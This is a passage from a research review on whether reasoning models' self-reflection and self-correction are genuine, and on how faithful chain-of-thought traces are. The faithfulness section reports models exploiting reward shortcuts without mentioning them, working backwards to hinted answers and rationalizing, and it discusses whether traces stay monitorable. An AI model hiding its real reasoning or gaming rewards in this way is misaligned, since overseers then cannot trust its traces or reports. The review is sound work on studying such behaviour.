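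Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, had models critique their own answers without seeing the answer key, then used the key only to filter out critiques that reached the wrong conclusion. The training set included both critiques that confirmed right answers and critiques that corrected wrong ones, so the student couldn't succeed by always finding fault.

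Fine-tuning on these critiques raised the average score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on four tests from 58.5 to 61.7 percent. Training on an equal number of the model's own correct solutions raised it only to 59.1 percent. The group then added reinforcement learning, with GPT-4o scoring the reflections in each trace from 0 to 10. A trace that rejected a correct step or accepted an incorrect one could score at most 2. The reflection score and a reward for correct answers together raised the average to 65.1 percent.

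This reward targets both misses and false alarms, provided GPT-4o can judge the steps correctly. But the group's measure of success, the "effective reflection ratio", doesn't. If $R(y_i)$ is the number of reflection markers in response $y_i$, the ratio is

$$\frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[y_i \text{ is right}]\,R(y_i)}{\sum_i R(y_i)},$$

the share of all markers that appear in right answers. If every response contained the same number of markers, this would simply equal accuracy. A model could also raise it by writing "wait" less often in the attempts that go wrong, where it has the most reason to reconsider.

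A second test comes closer to measuring recognition. The trained models critiqued another model's answers to the 30 AIME 2024 problems. Seven of those answers were right and 23 were wrong. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model corrected one wrong answer and spoiled two right ones. After fine-tuning on critiques it corrected four and spoiled one, and after reinforcement learning it corrected nine and spoiled one.

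However, another model made these errors, and the critic could have found the right answers by solving the problems itself. The fully trained model averaged 63.1 percent on the same competition when it worked alone, or about 19 of the 30 problems. When it critiqued the other model's answers, it finished with 15 right.

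## Do trained reflections change answers, or only sound like checking?

One way to judge a reflection is to compare the model's answers before and after it. If a model working on the shop problem gets 73.33, writes "wait" and ends with 75, the reflection is corrective. If the model gets 75, writes "wait", repeats the sum and keeps 75, the reflection is confirmatory. It is also confirmatory if the model starts with 73.33 and keeps it.

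In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for eight reasoning models, four trained by reinforcement learning and four by distillation.

### After the first answer

Each model wrote 3,427 traces on five sets of mathematics problems. Another model marked every line that answered the problem, and a program compared each one with the answer key. When people checked 426 of the marked answers, they accepted 94 percent. Kang and colleagues counted the text between one answer and the next as a reflection.

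More than 90 percent of the reflections confirmed an answer already given, and usually fewer than 2 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up 17 to 48 percent of the tokens, depending on the model.

These shares understate how much real checking took place. Most first answers were right, and a perfect checker would confirm them all. The marking also counted every restatement, so a trace that corrects 73.33 to 75 and then repeats 75 five times has one corrective reflection and five confirmatory ones. Measuring the change in accuracy from the first answer to the last avoids both problems. The figures below are average percentages over the five tests.

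| Model | Training | First answer right | Final answer right | Gain | Gain as a share of wrong first answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Reinforcement learning | 89.1 | 90.6 | 1.5 | 14 |
| Magistral Small | Reinforcement learning | 82.0 | 85.0 | 3.0 | 17 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Reinforcement learning | 79.3 | 82.4 | 3.1 | 15 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | Reinforcement learning | 78.8 | 81.2 | 2.4 | 11 |
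| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 81.2 | 84.7 | 3.5 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 79.8 | 81.4 | 1.6 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distillation | 62.3 | 65.1 | 2.8 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distillation | 61.5 | 64.4 | 2.9 | 8 |

Kang and colleagues put these net gains at 1.4 to 3.5 points (the table uses rounded scores).

The average gains differed widely between tests. Over the eight models, accuracy rose by 0.6 points on AIME 2024, 3.8 on MATH-500 and 6.0 on Olympiad Bench, another set of competition problems. Later reflection therefore removed about 2 percent of the first-answer errors on AIME 2024 and about 42 percent on MATH-500. Mistakes on easier problems may be easier to notice, but the difference may also reflect answer format. AIME answers are whole numbers, whereas answers on the other two tests can be long expressions. On those tests, an incomplete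 or badly formatted first answer could count as an error, and completing or reformatting it could count as a repair.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, found that when an early version of DeepSeek-R1 checked its work after answering, it fixed only five wrong answers, all by changing the formatting. QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, fixed none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

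They then took 62 traces in which one of these models had failed to correct a wrong answer, and cut each off after that answer. They prompted the model to find the cause of the failure, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy, and it corrected 43 of the 62. The model could evidently fix many errors it had missed in its own checking. But Chen and colleagues report no comparison with a fresh attempt at the same problems, and they didn't try the prompt on right answers, some of which the model might have changed to wrong ones.

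Kang and colleagues also used a detector to stop Qwen3-8B at its first answer, before any later reflection. This cut token use by 30 percent and lowered the average score by 3.8 points. On AIME 2024 the score fell by 4.2 points, even though the model's final answers had been only 0.4 points better than its first ones, so the detector probably stopped some traces before they had reached a real answer.

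### Before the first answer

Kang and colleagues' method misses corrections made in the middle of a derivation. A model might write "10 percent off overall", express doubt about it, and switch to 0.88 before calculating any price. Its first answer would then be 75, which the method would count as correct on the first try.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, used GPT-5 to pick out traces that went wrong, changed course at any point and reached the right answer. It found 22 among 4,800 traces from Qwen3-8B-Base, which hasn't had the later training in long reasoning. It found 755 in traces from Qwen3-8B, which has had that training, presumably out of the same number. Two models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 had 731 and 680.

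Distilled models therefore correct themselves by the functional standard, and far more often than base models do. Some of the difference may come from longer traces, which give a model more chances both to make mistakes and to fix them.

These successes are a small part of all the checking. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to label each line of traces from four reasoning models. Often a third or more of the lines were reflective. In Qwen3-8B, 40 to 58 percent of the reflective lines rechecked an earlier result, and 85 to 95 percent of those rechecks found nothing wrong. Most of the other reflective lines changed the strategy, but Long and colleagues didn't score whether those changes helped.

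Between 5 and 15 percent of rechecks corrected something, a higher rate than after a first answer. But a model that rechecked results at random could do as well if about a tenth of its results were wrong, and Long and colleagues don't report how many were.

Results from one method show that many rechecks are predictably useless. The method compares each new recheck with past ones in similar contexts, and prompts the model to move on if those rarely found an error. This saved up to 20 percent of the tokens with about the same accuracy.

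Kim and colleagues measured how often doubts were justified. They separated corrections prompted by a visible problem, such as a contradiction, from those prompted by doubt alone. When a reasoning model questioned its work with no visible problem, the work was wrong 24 percent of the time on average. The rate was 37 percent for the weakest of four models and 16 percent for Qwen3-14B. A lower rate doesn't necessarily mean worse judgement, since a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer to catch.

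Models reflect more on easier problems, where they need it less. Qwen3-8B gave an average of 6.9 answers per trace on MATH-500, where it was nearly always right, and 3.7 on AIME 2025. Long and colleagues also found the highest share of reflective lines on MATH-500, in all four models. A model that checked in response to signs of error should reflect more on harder problems, unless errors on those problems give fewer signs.

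### What students learn from more reflection

Kang and colleagues ran a training experiment that varied how much reflection the student models saw. They started with correct traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times, and cut copies of each trace after its first, second, and so on up to its sixth answer. The model that had written the trace then finished each copy with a final reply. Each of the six training sets had 28 million tokens, so the set with the most reflection covered 3,405 problems and the set with the least covered 6,754.

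After training on traces written by Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B scored an average of 4.05 points higher with the most reflective set than with the least reflective. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points and later reflection for only 0.3, even though the models wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per trace. With traces written by DeepSeek-R1, first answers contributed 2.65 points and later reflection 1.15, so the split depends on which model wrote the traces.

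The added text could hardly have taught the student to correct errors. All the traces were correct, including those cut at the first answer, so the reflections that followed must have mostly confirmed that answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that these reflections helped by showing the student several ways to solve the same problem. In the shop problem, for instance, a trace might calculate the price from 0.88 and then carry 75 forward through the discount and the tax. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

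A second experiment tested corrections directly. For each of 6,000 problems, the group had two traces by Qwen3-8B, one in which the model changed a wrong answer to a right one and one that was right throughout. They built five training sets, with corrective traces for 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the problems.

Training on corrective traces didn't make the students better at correcting themselves. Llama followed a wrong answer with a right one 5.0 percent of the time after training without corrective traces and 5.3 percent of the time after training only on corrective traces. For Qwen2.5, the rates were 4.1 and 3.6 percent. Final accuracy hardly changed either.

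The teacher, Qwen3-8B, wrote its traces without knowing the answers, so its mistakes and corrections were real. If imitating these corrections doesn't teach a student model to correct itself, then staged corrections can't be the only problem with traces written with the answer known. But the mistakes were still the teacher's, and a student may need to practise correcting its own.

The measure may also miss a modest improvement. It counts each time a student restates a wrong answer as another failure to correct it, and it excludes corrections made before the first answer.

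### Evidence that students copy the form

*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) compares the words that models use on AIME problems. A student distilled from DeepSeek-R1 used conversational words and logical connectors about as often as R1 did. This could mean that the student imitated R1 at the level of single tokens or that it learned to check its work, since a student that had learned to check would also pick up the vocabulary of checking.

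Experiments that change the training traces give better evidence. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, report that student models learned long reasoning about as well from traces with wrong answers or without reasoning keywords as from unaltered ones. Disrupting the structure of the traces harmed learning much more. They conclude that the content of individual steps hardly matters.

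This result is mixed evidence on whether trained self-correction is genuine. If student models do as well without the keywords, copying "wait" isn't what improves them. But the structure they depend on includes the order of the steps, in which checking a result comes after deriving it.

#### Traces with wrong answers

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, trained small models on traces that a correctness filter would discard. A larger model, Gemma 2 27B, wrote solutions, which the group sorted by whether the final answer was right. On GSM8K, Gemma 2 2B scored 40 percent after training on the solutions with wrong answers, 38 percent after training on those with right answers, and 29 percent after training on correct solutions written by people.

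A wrong final answer doesn't make the whole solution wrong, so this result doesn't necessarily show that form matters more than content. In a sample of ten solutions with wrong answers, six had only minor faults. Four of ten solutions with right answers were fundamentally flawed. In one of them, the model counted the same course selections twice and still arrived at the right total.

When the group had Gemma write solutions that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas, the students trained on them scored lower. On MATH-500, Gemma 2 2B scored 23 percent after training on solutions with right answers. Replacing a quarter of those solutions with the wrong ones lowered the score to 18 percent, and replacing all of them lowered it to 8 percent. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, the same student scored 36 percent after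 training on right answers and 16 percent after training on wrong ones.

Familiar wording separately improved results. A larger student, Gemma 2 9B, rose from 30 to 37 percent on MATH-500 when the group had a model paraphrase the human solutions without changing their content. So a student can benefit from a teacher's style, but it also needs steps that are mostly correct.

#### Right answers after wrong traces

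Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, paired correct answers to questions about a passage with incorrect traces. Each trace named a question type and quoted a fact as relevant, and both were wrong in the incorrect version. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three tests.

| Test and student | Trained without traces | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
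|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama 3.2 1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO QA, Llama 3.2 1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI QA, Llama 3.2 1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Incorrect traces beat correct ones in three of the seven rows. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of a trace is largely separate from that of the answer. Kambhampati and colleagues argued much the same using mazes.

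However, in the five rows for CoTemp and bAbI, students did better without traces than with correct ones. A student could find the answer in the passage regardless of the trace. Traces gave a large benefit only for Qwen3-1.7B on MARCO, where correct traces helped more than incorrect ones. In the shop problem, a student can't look up 75 dollars, so it may depend more on what it has written.

### Evidence that expressed doubt does some work

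Training models on traces without "wait" and other expressions of doubt made them less accurate, which suggests that these expressions are not only decoration. Kim and colleagues told five models to solve problems without expressing any uncertainty, kept 800 correct traces from each, and fine-tuned each model on its own traces. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy fell from 50 to 30 percent, and the 32-billion-parameter version's fell from 80 to 43.3 percent. The three models without reasoning training also got worse.

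These scores are from 30 problems, so the smaller DeepSeek model went from 15 right to 9. Kim and colleagues' main results also lack a control group trained on the models' ordinary traces. But in the earlier self-distillation study by Kim, Luo and colleagues, training on such traces lowered the same 7-billion-parameter model's score by less than 4 points, so fine-tuning alone probably doesn't explain a 20-point drop.

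It is less clear that the missing doubt explains the result. A model told to proceed without doubt may also skip checks and consider fewer alternatives, and the problems it solves that way are likely to be easier. The experiment shows that at least one of these differences matters, but the wording of doubt may matter least.

#### Adding doubt

The group also inserted expressions of doubt into wrong reasoning traces that had none. They cut off traces from Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base at various points and let the model continue either directly or after a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" The model reached the right answer in around 15 percent of cases with the phrase and less often without it. Without the phrase, it almost never did so when 90 percent of the trace was already in place.

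The phrase doesn't identify an error, so the model must have found a better route by itself. But every trace was wrong, as in Tsui's experiments with "Wait", so Kim and colleagues didn't test whether the same phrase might lead a model away from a right answer.

The last training experiment used LIMO, a public set of 800 long traces in which "wait" appears an average of 77 times per trace. Qwen2.5-7B and the two Qwen3 base models improved quickly, by a factor of up to 2.6 on AIME 2024. Other models of similar size and starting accuracy got worse on the same data. Before training, those models had assigned very low probabilities to words such as "wait".

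Kim and colleagues call expressed uncertainty a "linguistic habit", since 800 examples are too few to teach much mathematics. The other models' failure to improve suggests that copying the words isn't enough, and that a model needs some preparation before the habit is useful.

#### A proof that assumes its conclusion

They also offer a proof that occasional doubt is enough to bring a model to the right answer. Let $H_t$ be the model's uncertainty (its entropy) about the answer after $t$ tokens, and $\eta$ a threshold below which it counts as settled. Suppose that above the threshold, the model expresses doubt with probability at least $\rho$ at each step, and that each expression of doubt lowers its uncertainty by at least $\delta$. Then the expected number of steps until it settles is at most

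$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[H_0] - \eta}{\rho\,\delta},$$

because uncertainty falls by at least $\rho\delta$ per step on average.

The arithmetic is right if no other step raises the uncertainty, which the proof assumes. The proof also assumes that doubt is informative, so it can't support that claim. The bound shows only when a model will settle on an answer, not whether the answer will be right, because a model that is completely sure of 73.33 has zero uncertainty even if 73.33 is wrong.

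#### Blocking the words

In *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) blocked two DeepSeek models from using about 35 words, including "wait", "hmm" and "maybe". For comparison, they also blocked other words that the models used equally often. The experiment that penalized uncertainty words in reinforcement learning had no such comparison. The table gives first-attempt scores for the 7-billion-parameter model.

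| Words blocked | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU-Pro | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 38.7 | 21.6 | 91.2 |
| Reflection markers | 66.0 | 41.5 | 23.4 | 89.5 |
| Equally common words | 64.9 | 39.4 | 20.5 | 88.4 |

Blocking the markers improved three of the four scores and did less harm than blocking ordinary words. The smaller model (1.5 billion parameters) did worse on both mathematics tests, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 15.1 to 10.1 percent.

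When Kim and colleagues blocked nine similar words in two larger DeepSeek models, accuracy dropped by around 10 percent. Yu and colleagues' length limit may explain much of this disagreement. They stopped every trace at 4,096 tokens, but the 7-billion-parameter model often needs over 10,000 for a hard problem. It scored 21.6 percent on AIME 2024 under this limit, less than half of what it scores when allowed longer traces. Anything that discourages extra checking could help the model finish within the limit.

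Both groups saw models go on checking without the blocked words. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the model writes "There must be a mistake in my understanding", rereads the problem and revises its solution. When they instead asked the model to avoid these words, it sometimes wrote "wait" more often. Counting the words is therefore a poor way to measure checking, whether a privileged teacher has penalized them or a decoding rule has blocked them.

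### Does reinforcement learning produce a different kind of reflection?

During reinforcement learning, a model has no corrections to copy and keeps only habits that tend to accompany right answers. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone and described an "aha moment" in which an intermediate version stopped to reconsider. The company wrote that such behaviours "emerge as a result of the model's interaction with the reinforcement learning environment". If so, they might work better than habits that a student model has copied.

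Zichen Liu and colleagues disputed the "aha moment" in a 2025 blog post. According to Kim and colleagues, Liu's team found that apparent self-reflection often turns into repetition instead of leading to constructive revisions. Long and colleagues take a middle view. They hold that pre-trained models reflect sporadically and to little effect, and that reinforcement learning makes reflection more frequent and apparently more effective.

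Essential AI's *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) traces reflection back to pre-training, the first stage of training. The researchers tested 40 versions of OLMo 2, an open model, saved at different points in pre-training. They gave each version some wrong reasoning, added "Wait," and let it continue. Some of the reasoning contained planted errors, and some came from the model's own failed attempts.

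The tests ran each model version on six sets of problems, for 240 combinations. The model recovered from a planted error at least once in 231 of them, and from an error of its own at least once in 154. One recovery in a whole dataset is a very low threshold, but the trends are more informative. The researchers correlated the amount of pre-training with how often the model explicitly acknowledged an error and how often it reached the right answer.

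| Test | Planted errors: acknowledged | Planted errors: right answer | Own errors: acknowledged | Own errors: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GSM8K | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| TriviaQA | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.09 |

Acknowledgement and repair of planted errors both increased with training. Acknowledgement of the models' own errors also increased steadily, but repair lagged far behind, partly because the researchers kept only questions that every version of a given size had failed, so the problems were hard. All the reasoning was also wrong, so a model could acknowledge more errors just by saying "I think I got it wrong" more readily. Even so, the language of correction clearly appears before reinforcement learning, and before models have much ability to correct their own work.

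They also argue that explicit reflection causes recoveries. For planted errors in word problems, they found that accuracy after "Wait," fits the formula

$$A_{\text{wait}} = e\,A_{\text{told}} + (1-e)\,A_{\text{silent}},$$

where $e$ is the share of cases in which the model acknowledges an error, $A_{\text{told}}$ is its accuracy after the words "Wait, I made a mistake", and $A_{\text{silent}}$ is its accuracy when it gets no such cue and acknowledges nothing. A model that comes to acknowledge the error thus does about as well as one whose text already admits it. That is consistent with a causal role, but models may also acknowledge errors mainly on problems they could have solved anyway.

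Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to change how much models gain from reflecting after a first answer. In Kang and colleagues' comparison, later reflection added an average of 2.5 points for the four models trained with reinforcement learning and 2.7 for the four distilled models. The group also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. First answers improved by 7.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 in the 32-billion-parameter one, while the gain from later reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

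Ordinary reinforcement learning gives models little incentive to improve later reflection, because a right answer earns the same reward whether the model reaches it at once or after a correction. SCoRe got larger gains from revision by adding a reward bonus for improvement between attempts. The better first answers might also include more corrections made during the derivation. Kang and colleagues' method can't distinguish those answers from ones the model got right directly.

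### Newer models

Studies from 2026 still find empty reflection. In an example from *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026), GLM-4.7-Flash works on a puzzle about the weights of apples and chocolate bars. It settles the calculation, considers whether the user copied the numbers wrongly, and concludes that "the math is solid". It then writes "Wait" and proposes yet another reading of the question. The trace is 2,583 tokens long, and the model never finds an error.

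Researchers also still treat reflective phrases as evidence of checking. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) trains models to recover from mistakes, and reports that the trained model wrote "I was wrong" 88 times on AIME 2024, compared with 60 for a baseline, and "reconsider" 66 times, compared with 29. The paper presents the higher counts as a sign that the model monitors its reasoning, but they don't show how often the model had been wrong or whether it then got the problem right.

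Chen and colleagues found more effective self-monitoring when they repeated their analysis on MiniMax-M2, a newer model than R1 and QwQ, which suggests improvement. They studied only open models because they needed unedited traces, and none of the other studies counts corrections in the traces of the leading closed models either.

The clearest recent figures come from *REIN* (2026), which trains a model to reflect on a draft answer and to abstain when the draft is unreliable. Reflection repaired 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0 percent) and spoiled 22 of 2,454 right ones (0.9 percent). The net gain was 1.9 points, about the same as in Kang and colleagues' models. But with 77 percent of drafts right, revision raises accuracy only when the repair rate is more than 3.3 times the spoiling rate, and here it was 12 times as high. Revising at random would not repair some wrong answers while leaving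 nearly all the right ones alone. Nearly nine in ten wrong drafts still went uncorrected.

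## Does the written correction match what happens inside the model?

A trace can contain a valid check that had no effect on the answer, and a model can correct an error without mentioning it. Faithfulness is the degree to which a written trace reflects the process that produced the answer. Researchers can't determine that process from the text, so in early tests they changed the prompt or the trace and observed the effect on the answer.

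### Changing the prompt or the trace

According to the critical essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) changed the prompt, building sets of similar questions that differed in a biasing feature. The feature changed the models' answers, but the traces didn't mention it. In the shop problem, a prompt might add that a professor believes the original price was 80 dollars. If the model then answers 80 and its trace contains only arithmetic, the trace has left out the reason for the answer.

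In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) used hints of this kind on reasoning models. They report that rewarding right answers made traces slightly more faithful, but the benefit soon levelled off. When they trained models on tasks where an illegitimate shortcut earned a high score, the models learned the shortcut and in most cases almost never mentioned it. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong post objected that using such a hint takes so little thought that a model can do it without writing anything down.

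Lanham and colleagues (2023) changed the trace instead. Their methods included cutting a Claude model's trace short, adding mistakes to it and paraphrasing it, according to *Lie to Me* (2026). If the answer stays the same afterwards, the model probably didn't depend on the part that changed. In one family of models, a 13-billion-parameter model depended on its traces more than both smaller and larger ones did. But a strong model may not need a trace for an easy problem, so low dependence can be a sign of ability. A follow-up study, *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, is named after this problem.

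When researchers add a mistake to a model's reasoning trace and the model still reaches the right answer, it may have ignored the trace, or it may have noticed the mistake and repaired it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (Yee, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls a recovery faithful if the model explicitly identifies the error, and unfaithful if it doesn't. By this rule, a silent repair is unfaithful even if the model detected the error.

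### The evidence in 2026

Researchers still disagree about how far to trust traces. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) collects reasons for distrust. In one case, a prompt hinted that the answer was 4, and the model wrote a derivation ending in 4. An analysis of its internal activity indicated that it had worked backwards, inventing an intermediate value of 0.8 because four-fifths is 0.8. Someone who writes a trace already knowing the answer can do the same. In another case, a model calculated a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 when it should have been 13, then used 13 in the next calculation without comment.

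Models also rationalize without hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025), a model answered "no" to two opposite questions and changed its arguments to justify each answer.

Other researchers argue that an incomplete trace can still be informative. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) examined traces that failed the hint test because they didn't mention the hint. In some models, more than half of these traces were faithful by other measures. When models had more room to write, a larger share of traces mentioned the hint, up to 90 percent in some settings. An unmentioned hint can also affect the answer through the trace. For example, the professor's 80 might lead a model to write a faulty calculation, which then determines the answer.

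A model can also hide its use of a hint more easily when using it takes little computation. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested 11 models from six families on hints that required a calculation to follow. If the calculation was too long for a single pass through the network, it generally appeared in the trace. This suggests that a model could compare 64.53 with 66 without writing anything down, but would usually have to write out a long recalculation.

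An incomplete trace can still help people predict what a model will do. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models tried to predict a model's behaviour with and without its explanations. For the best-performing models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The conclusion was the same when reasoning traces were used as the explanations. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, also concludes that traces may contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. METR suggests thinking of a trace as a scratchpad that the model uses for memory and planning, not as a narrative of its thoughts.

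According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some results but measure faithfulness differently.

### Signs of failure inside the model

To find out whether an error leaves a sign that the model doesn't write down, researchers look at its internal activity. As a model processes each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, $h$. A linear probe learns a weight for each number and uses the weighted sum to make a prediction, such as the probability that the attempt is wrong:

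$$p(\text{wrong} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers can steer the model by changing these numbers as it writes. A direction is a fixed pattern of changes across the numbers, and steering adds or subtracts it.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes on traces for 100 mathematics problems. They evaluated the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong trace gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe reached 0.95 on 200 new problems. The model's stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong traces and 4.87 for right ones. Stated confidence still predicted errors better than guessing,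 with an AUROC of 0.67.

On a smaller set of 89 cases, the probe scored 0.79 with only the first step of the trace and 0.80 with the full trace, so removing the later steps barely lowered its score. A classifier based on the words in the first step scored 0.59, which the group takes as evidence that the model conceals what it knows. But that classifier uses only word frequencies, so it couldn't detect a wrong sum or a bad plan that a competent reader would see.

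They then tried to use the signal to improve the answers. The table shows accuracy before and after each attempt, in percent.

| Intervention | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Steering away from the error direction (best setting) | 53 → 56 | 60 → 64 |
| Using the probe to choose from 12 attempts | 60 → 62 | 70 → 70 |
| Retrying every problem | 60 → 57 | 70 → 67 |
| Replacing activity with that from a right attempt | 65 → 35 | 33 → 33 |

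Even when the group told the models to retry only their wrong answers, accuracy rose by just 1 point. They conclude that the signal indicates errors but doesn't cause the models to correct them.

The second row of the table suggests that the probe may instead have learned mainly which problems are hard. That would give it a high AUROC across problems but wouldn't help it choose between attempts at the same one. For 88 percent of the problems, at least one of the smaller model's 12 attempts was right, so a probe that could recognize right attempts should have raised accuracy far above 62 percent, and majority voting reached 75 percent.

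Yuan and colleagues checked whether the probe detects only difficulty by comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem. In three of the four ordinary models, the wrong attempts scored clearly higher on average, so the probe does detect something besides difficulty. In the fourth, Qwen2.5-14B, there was almost no difference. In their one reasoning model, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the right attempts scored slightly higher, though they had only 14 suitable problems. They don't report this comparison for the first step alone, where a sense of difficulty is the most obvious explanation.

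#### Knowing about an error without predicting failure

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) planted wrong intermediate answers in multi-step arithmetic problems. Its probes distinguished altered from unaltered problems with an AUROC above 0.98 in all the models tested. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of error still detected the fifth with an AUROC above 0.91, so they hadn't just memorized what each kind looks like.

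The same probes couldn't predict whether the planted error would make the final answer wrong, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53. Each of the four models running without extended reasoning gave 258 responses and expressed no doubt in any of them. When asked for a confidence score, models almost always gave extreme values, and their high-confidence answers were wrong about as often as their low-confidence ones.

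These results don't contradict the 0.95 that Yuan and colleagues found, because the two probes were trained for different tasks. Yuan and colleagues trained theirs to predict failure, whereas Goel and colleagues trained theirs to detect a planted error and then tested it on predicting failure without retraining it. The chance-level result is also imprecise because planted errors caused few failures. The models solved only 23 to 31 percent of the unaltered problems, and planted errors lowered that by 4 to 8 points.

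Using the probe's output to correct errors gave mixed results. In the safest method, the model wrote several continuations, and the one the probe scored as least like an error was kept. In Llama 3.1 8B, this corrected four wrong answers and made no correct answers wrong. When the model instead regenerated the corrupted step, nearly as many answers changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

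### Errors that disappear in the final answer

Reasoning models write their thinking before a separate final answer, so a mistake in the thinking may not appear in the answer. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, measured how often this happens. They had GPT-5 write the opening of a trace containing one arithmetic error, placed that opening at the start of a model's thinking, and let the model continue.

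In one problem, a woman has 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for 2 dollars each. The planted opening of the reasoning adds 3 and 4 to get 6. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 continued from there to a total of 20 dollars. Its final answer was the correct amount, 18 dollars, with no mention of the discrepancy.

On grade-school problems from GSM8K, three distilled R1 models corrected the planted error in their thinking less than 6 percent of the time. In 55 to 78 percent of cases, they left the error uncorrected but still gave the right final answer. Qwen3-4B corrected the error in its thinking in 42.7 percent of cases, and in another 20.1 percent it gave the right answer without a written correction. Distillation alone can't explain why the R1 models so often left out the correction, since Alibaba also used distillation to train its smaller Qwen3 models.

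Phan and colleagues attribute these recoveries to a "hidden critique ability" that detects the error without putting it into words. A simpler explanation is that the model solves the problem again while writing its final answer. Phan and colleagues tested this and other explanations with variants of the experiment. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the thinking was wrong but the final answer was right.

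| Model | Original test | Newly written problems | Question hidden | Told to rely on its thinking | Thinking ended right after the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1 | 48.7 | 12.1 | 12.2 | 80.5 |
| R1 distilled, 8B | 55.1 | 68.5 | 41.4 | 31.6 | 67.3 |
| R1 distilled, 14B | 77.4 | 71.2 | 62.0 | 55.3 | 77.6 |
| R1 distilled, 32B | 74.0 | 71.6 | 66.8 | 62.6 | 80.1 |

The newly written problems make it unlikely that the models had memorized the answers. The models also still recovered when the group hid the question, so the group concludes that they aren't simply ignoring the trace and starting over. But in the group's example, the trace restates that there are 16 eggs, that 3 and 4 are used, and that the price is 2 dollars, so a model can solve the problem again from those numbers. The model does this in its final answer, calculating 3 + 4 = 7, 16 − 7 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18.

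The models' own errors also fit this explanation. Without planted errors, they reached the right answer after wrong thinking on at most 1.9 percent of all GSM8K problems, but most of their thinking was right, so they had few errors to recover from. When their thinking was wrong, they recovered in about 5 to 11 percent of cases. A model that can add 3 and 4 will get 7 when it repeats the calculation, even if a planted line gives a different sum, but if it misread the question, it will probably misread it again. Repeating their own mistakes may also have limited the students trained on planted errors.

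A model that recovers by solving the problem again meets the functional standard for self-correction, but it meets the causal standard only if an error signal made it recalculate. These models often write out a short worked solution after their thinking, so they may redo the calculation whether or not it was wrong. The experiments don't rule out a hidden error signal, but most of the recoveries can be explained without one.

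#### The critique vector

Phan and colleagues also looked for the ability inside the models. For each of 1,000 problems $q$, they recorded the average activity during the final answer in two cases. In one, the model recovered from a planted error, and in the other its thinking had been right all along. They define the critique vector as the average difference,

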